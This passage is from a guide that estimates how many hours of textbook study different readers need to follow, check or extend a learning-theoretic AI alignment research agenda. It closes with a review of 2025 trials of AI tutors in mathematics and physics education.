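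This agreement is weaker than it looks because it depends on a guess about how long the exercises take. If each of the 50 exercises took three hours instead of 90 minutes, they would take 150 hours in total, and the course estimate would leave only 12 to 16 minutes to read each page. A total workload can't show how a student divides the time between reading and solving problems.

Finishing the bandit text, including every exercise, could take nearly 700 hours. Its more than 350 exercises would take over 525 hours at 90 minutes each, and reading its 483 pages would take another 161 hours at 20 minutes per page. A reader who did all of this could still know little about MDPs or credal sets.

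### Records of people who taught themselves

Two people in the alignment field published detailed accounts of studying mathematics on their own. Nate Soares wrote *The mechanics of my recent productivity* about five months after he began. He reportedly studied five to seven hours a day. Over five months, that could total anywhere from about 540 hours (five hours a day, weekdays only) to about 1,060 (seven hours every day), a range of little use for estimating how long a single chapter takes.

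Alex Turner (TurnTrout) wrote a series called *Becoming Stronger* reviewing the books he read in 2018, including Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right*, both volumes of Tao's *Analysis*, and Sutton and Barto's book on reinforcement learning. He finished about one textbook a month in the first few months.

For comparison, a textbook with 350 pages and 50 exercises takes about 58, 117 or 233 hours to read at 10, 20 or 40 minutes per page. The exercises take another 75 hours, for totals of 133, 192 and 308 hours. Someone who studies 30 hours a week has about 130 hours in a month, so only the fastest rate allows about a book a month. Turner may have studied more than that, read faster or skipped exercises. Some of the books are also short, and most are easier than the bandit text. His monthly pace alone doesn't show which of these factors explain it.

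These records are weak evidence because they describe two unusually motivated people, and those who give up early rarely publish an account. The books are mostly undergraduate texts, and a pace of one book per month doesn't tell us how many hours each took. The records do show that someone can keep up this kind of study for months, but they can't confirm a figure of 20 or 40 minutes per page.

Course and reading-group schedules provide another check on the calendar time, but not on the hours. In CWI's *MLT 2024* (2024), a Dutch master's course, students spent six weeks on most of part I of the learning-theory text and some material on Rademacher complexity, with proof exercises every week. The course then covered UCB and Exp3 in a single lecture. The *Reinforcement Learning and Bandit Algorithms Joint Reading Group* (2024) went through Foster and Rakhlin's notes more slowly, meeting for two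 hours every two weeks from January to July. At 40 minutes per page, reading the roughly 200 pages of the current version over those seven months would take about 4.5 hours a week.

### Schedules for three readers

The schedules below are estimates for three kinds of reader:

- **A mathematics graduate** has taken analysis and probability and is used to writing proofs. This reader needs 10 minutes per page to follow and 20 to check.
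- **A machine-learning engineer** once knew analysis but has forgotten much of it. The rates are 20 and 40 minutes, plus time for revision.
- **An undergraduate** knows calculus and linear algebra and has written some proofs, but hasn't taken analysis or a full course in probability. The rates are the same as for the engineer, but there is more missing mathematics to learn first.

The table lists the texts in reading order. Each pair of numbers gives the hours for following and for checking, including the exercises. The exercises for a text may come from a course that uses it.

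| Reading, in order | Pages | Exercises | Hours, mathematics graduate | Hours, engineer or undergraduate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theory text, ch. 2–7 and sections 21.1–21.2 | 60 / 60 | 4 / 12 | 16 / 38 | 26 / 58 |
| Bandit text, ch. 1–7, 9, 11, 13–15 | 59 / 98 | 5 / 16 | 17 / 57 | 27 / 89 |
| Bandit text, ch. 18–21, 24, 27, 34, 36 and section 35.1 | 50 / 70 | 2 / 8 | 11 / 35 | 20 / 59 |
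| RL monograph, ch. 1 and 7 and appendix A | 15 / 35 | 2 / 6 | 6 / 21 | 8 / 32 |
| Gelb's sequence, parts two and three | 25 / 40 | 1 / 2 | 6 / 16 | 10 / 30 |
| Decision-making notes, sections 4.4–4.7 and 5.3, ch. 7 and 8 | 30 / 60 | 1 / 6 | 7 / 29 | 12 / 49 |
| Total (before rounding) | 239 / 363 | 15 / 50 | 62 / 196 | 102 / 317 |

The engineer also needs about 20 hours to review analysis and probability before following the papers, or 84 hours (half of a 12-unit MIT course) before checking them. The undergraduate needs about half a course in probability (84 hours) to follow the papers, and full courses in analysis and probability (336 hours) to check them.

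Extending the theory takes further reading. Kosoy recommends certain parts of the bandit text, and the remaining chapters of those parts add 84 pages. The more advanced sections of the RL monograph add about 40. The estimate also includes 30 harder problems at three hours each and, for the engineer and the undergraduate, a 168-hour course in measure-theoretic probability.

| Reader | Level | Hours | Weeks at 10 hours | Weeks at 30 hours |
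|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics graduate | Following | 60 | 6 | 2 |
| | Checking | 200 | 20 | 7 |
| | Extending | 330 | 33 | 11 |
| Machine-learning engineer | Following | 120 | 12 | 4 |
| | Checking | 400 | 40 | 13 |
| | Extending | 740 | 74 | 25 |
| Undergraduate | Following | 190 | 19 | 6 |
| | Checking | 650 | 65 | 22 |
| | Extending | 990 | 99 | 33 |

These figures cover only preparation, so they exclude the time spent reading the alignment papers. The figures for extending them also exclude time spent on original research.

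At 10 hours a week, an engineer who wants to check proofs would revise analysis and probability until about week 8. The learning-theory text would take until week 14 and the two blocks of the bandit text until week 29, when the engineer could start Kosoy's thesis. The monograph, Gelb's sequence and the decision-making notes would take until week 40, and Appel and Kosoy's paper would come last. A mathematics graduate could start the thesis in about week 13. An undergraduate would have to wait until about week 54, but would spend more than half of that time on courses that are part of a mathematics degree.

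The last column assumes 30 hours of study a week, which is optimistic for most people. In *An update on my self-studying*, someone who taught themselves mathematics reports that even four hours in one day is difficult. At that pace, 30 hours takes seven and a half days. Studying five days a week gives 20 hours, so the mathematics graduate would need 10 weeks to reach the checking level instead of seven.

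If the exercises take three hours each, checking takes the mathematics graduate about 270 hours instead of 200. Readers can replace the guesses with their own numbers after a week by timing one chapter and three exercises. Chapter 7 of the bandit text is a good test because it has a complete regret proof and only eight pages before the exercises. A reader who needs six hours for those pages, or 45 minutes per page, should expect the other chapters to take longer than the estimates in the table.

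### Where applicants are expected to start

University courses differ more in their prerequisites than in their topics. MIT lists none for Rakhlin's course. EPFL requires an introduction to machine learning and expects students to know probability, random processes, algorithms and information theory. FU Berlin's *Mathematics of Reinforcement Learning/ Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2026) requires two probability courses and advanced knowledge of measure-theoretic probability. EPFL's prerequisites are a better guide for someone who wants to follow the theorems, and FU Berlin's for someone who wants to check every step.

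Kosoy asks for much more from people who want to do research with her. For the 2026 PIBBSS summer fellowship, she described the typical applicant as a doctoral student or postdoc in mathematics or computer science. She didn't insist on formal credentials, but she required a strong mathematics background and research experience, including proving original, non-trivial theorems. A strong candidate would also have a publication, a preprint or comparable work.

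Applicants only earned bonus points for knowing the subjects on Kosoy's *learning theoretic agenda reading list*, and the list was part of the fellowship's teaching material. This suggests that she considers this knowledge easier to acquire than the ability to prove something new. So an applicant who already checks proofs comfortably should probably spend the next 100 hours on a small original result rather than on another textbook.

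The projects she offered weren't necessarily large. A typical one took an existing idea from the agenda and explained it in more detail or more rigorously than anyone had before, perhaps with proofs of some basic results. A self-taught reader could attempt a similar project at home, and the write-up would be useful evidence in an application.

The theory track of the ten-week MATS programme has less specific requirements. Selectors look for mathematical maturity, independence and clear writing. They care less about a candidate's background than about demonstrated ability to do hard formal work, ideally in writing they can read. One mentor, who studies when one learning agent can trust another, rates fit roughly as philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. He warns that people who are excellent at mathematics but have no philosophy may struggle to see which assumptions and theorems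 are useful.

These requirements are for people who want to join a research programme. They shouldn't discourage anyone who only wants to know what a theorem assumes, since that takes no original research.

### Whether to study first or start with a paper

Some people recommend working through the textbooks before reading a research paper. Others prefer to start with the paper, list everything they don't understand and look it up. The choice matters most for undergraduates, who would wait a year before seeing an alignment theorem if they read the textbooks first.

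Turner's experience supports starting early. Despite his record with textbooks, he has said that he learned most of what he knows about reinforcement learning from his own research, conversations with other students and classes. He often found it quicker to derive a result about MDPs than to find it in a book. He also learned about bandits while working on search algorithms, not from a textbook.

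Looking up background only as needed can save a lot of time. To check the step in Kosoy's thesis that uses the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a reader needs the bandit text's sections on conditional expectation (2.6), martingales (3.3) and subgaussian variables (5.3). These total about eight pages, or a little over five hours at 40 minutes per page. Reading all 34 pages of chapters 2, 3 and 5, excluding exercises, would take almost 23 hours.

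The argument for studying first is that readers can only look up what they know they are missing. Someone who meets an unfamiliar word will search for it, but may not notice when a familiar one, such as "regret", is defined against a different benchmark. A textbook also shows how the results fit together. Even advocates of reading whole textbooks often advise against mastering every detail, because a quick read of the later chapters can still show readers what topics exist and where to find them.

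Looking things up also becomes slow when one gap leads to another. A reader without analysis may look up martingales and find that the definition depends on conditional expectation, which in turn depends on σ-algebras. After several such steps, reading the chapter in order would have been quicker. People who advise skipping prerequisites sometimes say the advice is not for those who already struggle with a normal course load, and that restriction seems sensible here.

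Someone who wants to follow one paper can start with the paper, but someone who wants to check proofs should first study chapters 4, 5 and 7 of the bandit text. These chapters have 25 pages, excluding exercises, and take about 8 hours at 20 minutes per page or 17 hours at 40 minutes per page. After that, the gaps in a paper will usually be small enough to fill one at a time. I know of no trial that compares these approaches for research-level mathematics, so this is a judgement based on how the material fits together.

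Readers will forget some of what they learn early on. In *Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching*, Turner recommends flashcard software that schedules reviews at increasing intervals. He thinks that this and a few other habits might have doubled the benefit of his studies, though he didn't measure it. Ten minutes of review a day adds up to about 23 hours over 20 weeks, which is modest for a 200-hour plan. Good cards for this subject would cover a theorem's benchmark and assumptions as well as its rate.

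### AI tutors

An AI model can explain a step within seconds, which might shorten all these schedules, but it might also do the work that the reader was supposed to learn from. Three trials published in 2025 suggest that the result depends on how the AI tutor responds.

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. The students practised mathematics with their usual materials, with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, or with a version that used teachers' guidance to give hints instead of answers. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48% and the hint-giving version by 127%. On a later exam taken without help, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without a chatbot, while students who had used the hint-giving version scored about the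 same as those without one.

A trial in British secondary schools, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), was more encouraging. The 165 students got help with mathematics on an online platform, either by chatting with human tutors or through messages that Google's LearnLM model drafted and a human tutor checked. On new problems from the next topic, students in the LearnLM group succeeded 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those with human tutors alone. The tutors approved about three quarters of the drafts with almost no changes.

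In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues tested 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student learned one topic at home with an AI tutor and another in an interactive class. With the tutor, the median learning gain was more than twice as large, and the median study time was 49 minutes, compared with 60 in class. But the researchers had given the tutor carefully written solutions to the problems, and the students took the test soon after each lesson.

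None of these trials tested graduate mathematics or months of solitary study. The comparison groups also had teachers or classes, while readers of these books would otherwise have only a book. The Turkish trial used a model from 2023, and current models are much better at mathematics. They make fewer mistakes, which helps a reader who can't spot them, but they can also produce a complete proof for almost any exercise in these books, which makes it easier to skip the practice. Better models therefore don't necessarily remove the problem that Bastani and colleagues found.

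This evidence does not justify reducing the estimated hours. Taking 49 minutes instead of 60 would cut the engineer's 317 hours of reading and exercises to about 259, but there is no good reason to expect the same saving when the alternative is a book and the task is to learn to check proofs. A safer approach is to work on each exercise alone first, then ask the model for one hint rather than a solution, and write out the proof again without help a day later. If the text has an official solution, the reader can give it to the model so that the hint is based on a correct proof.
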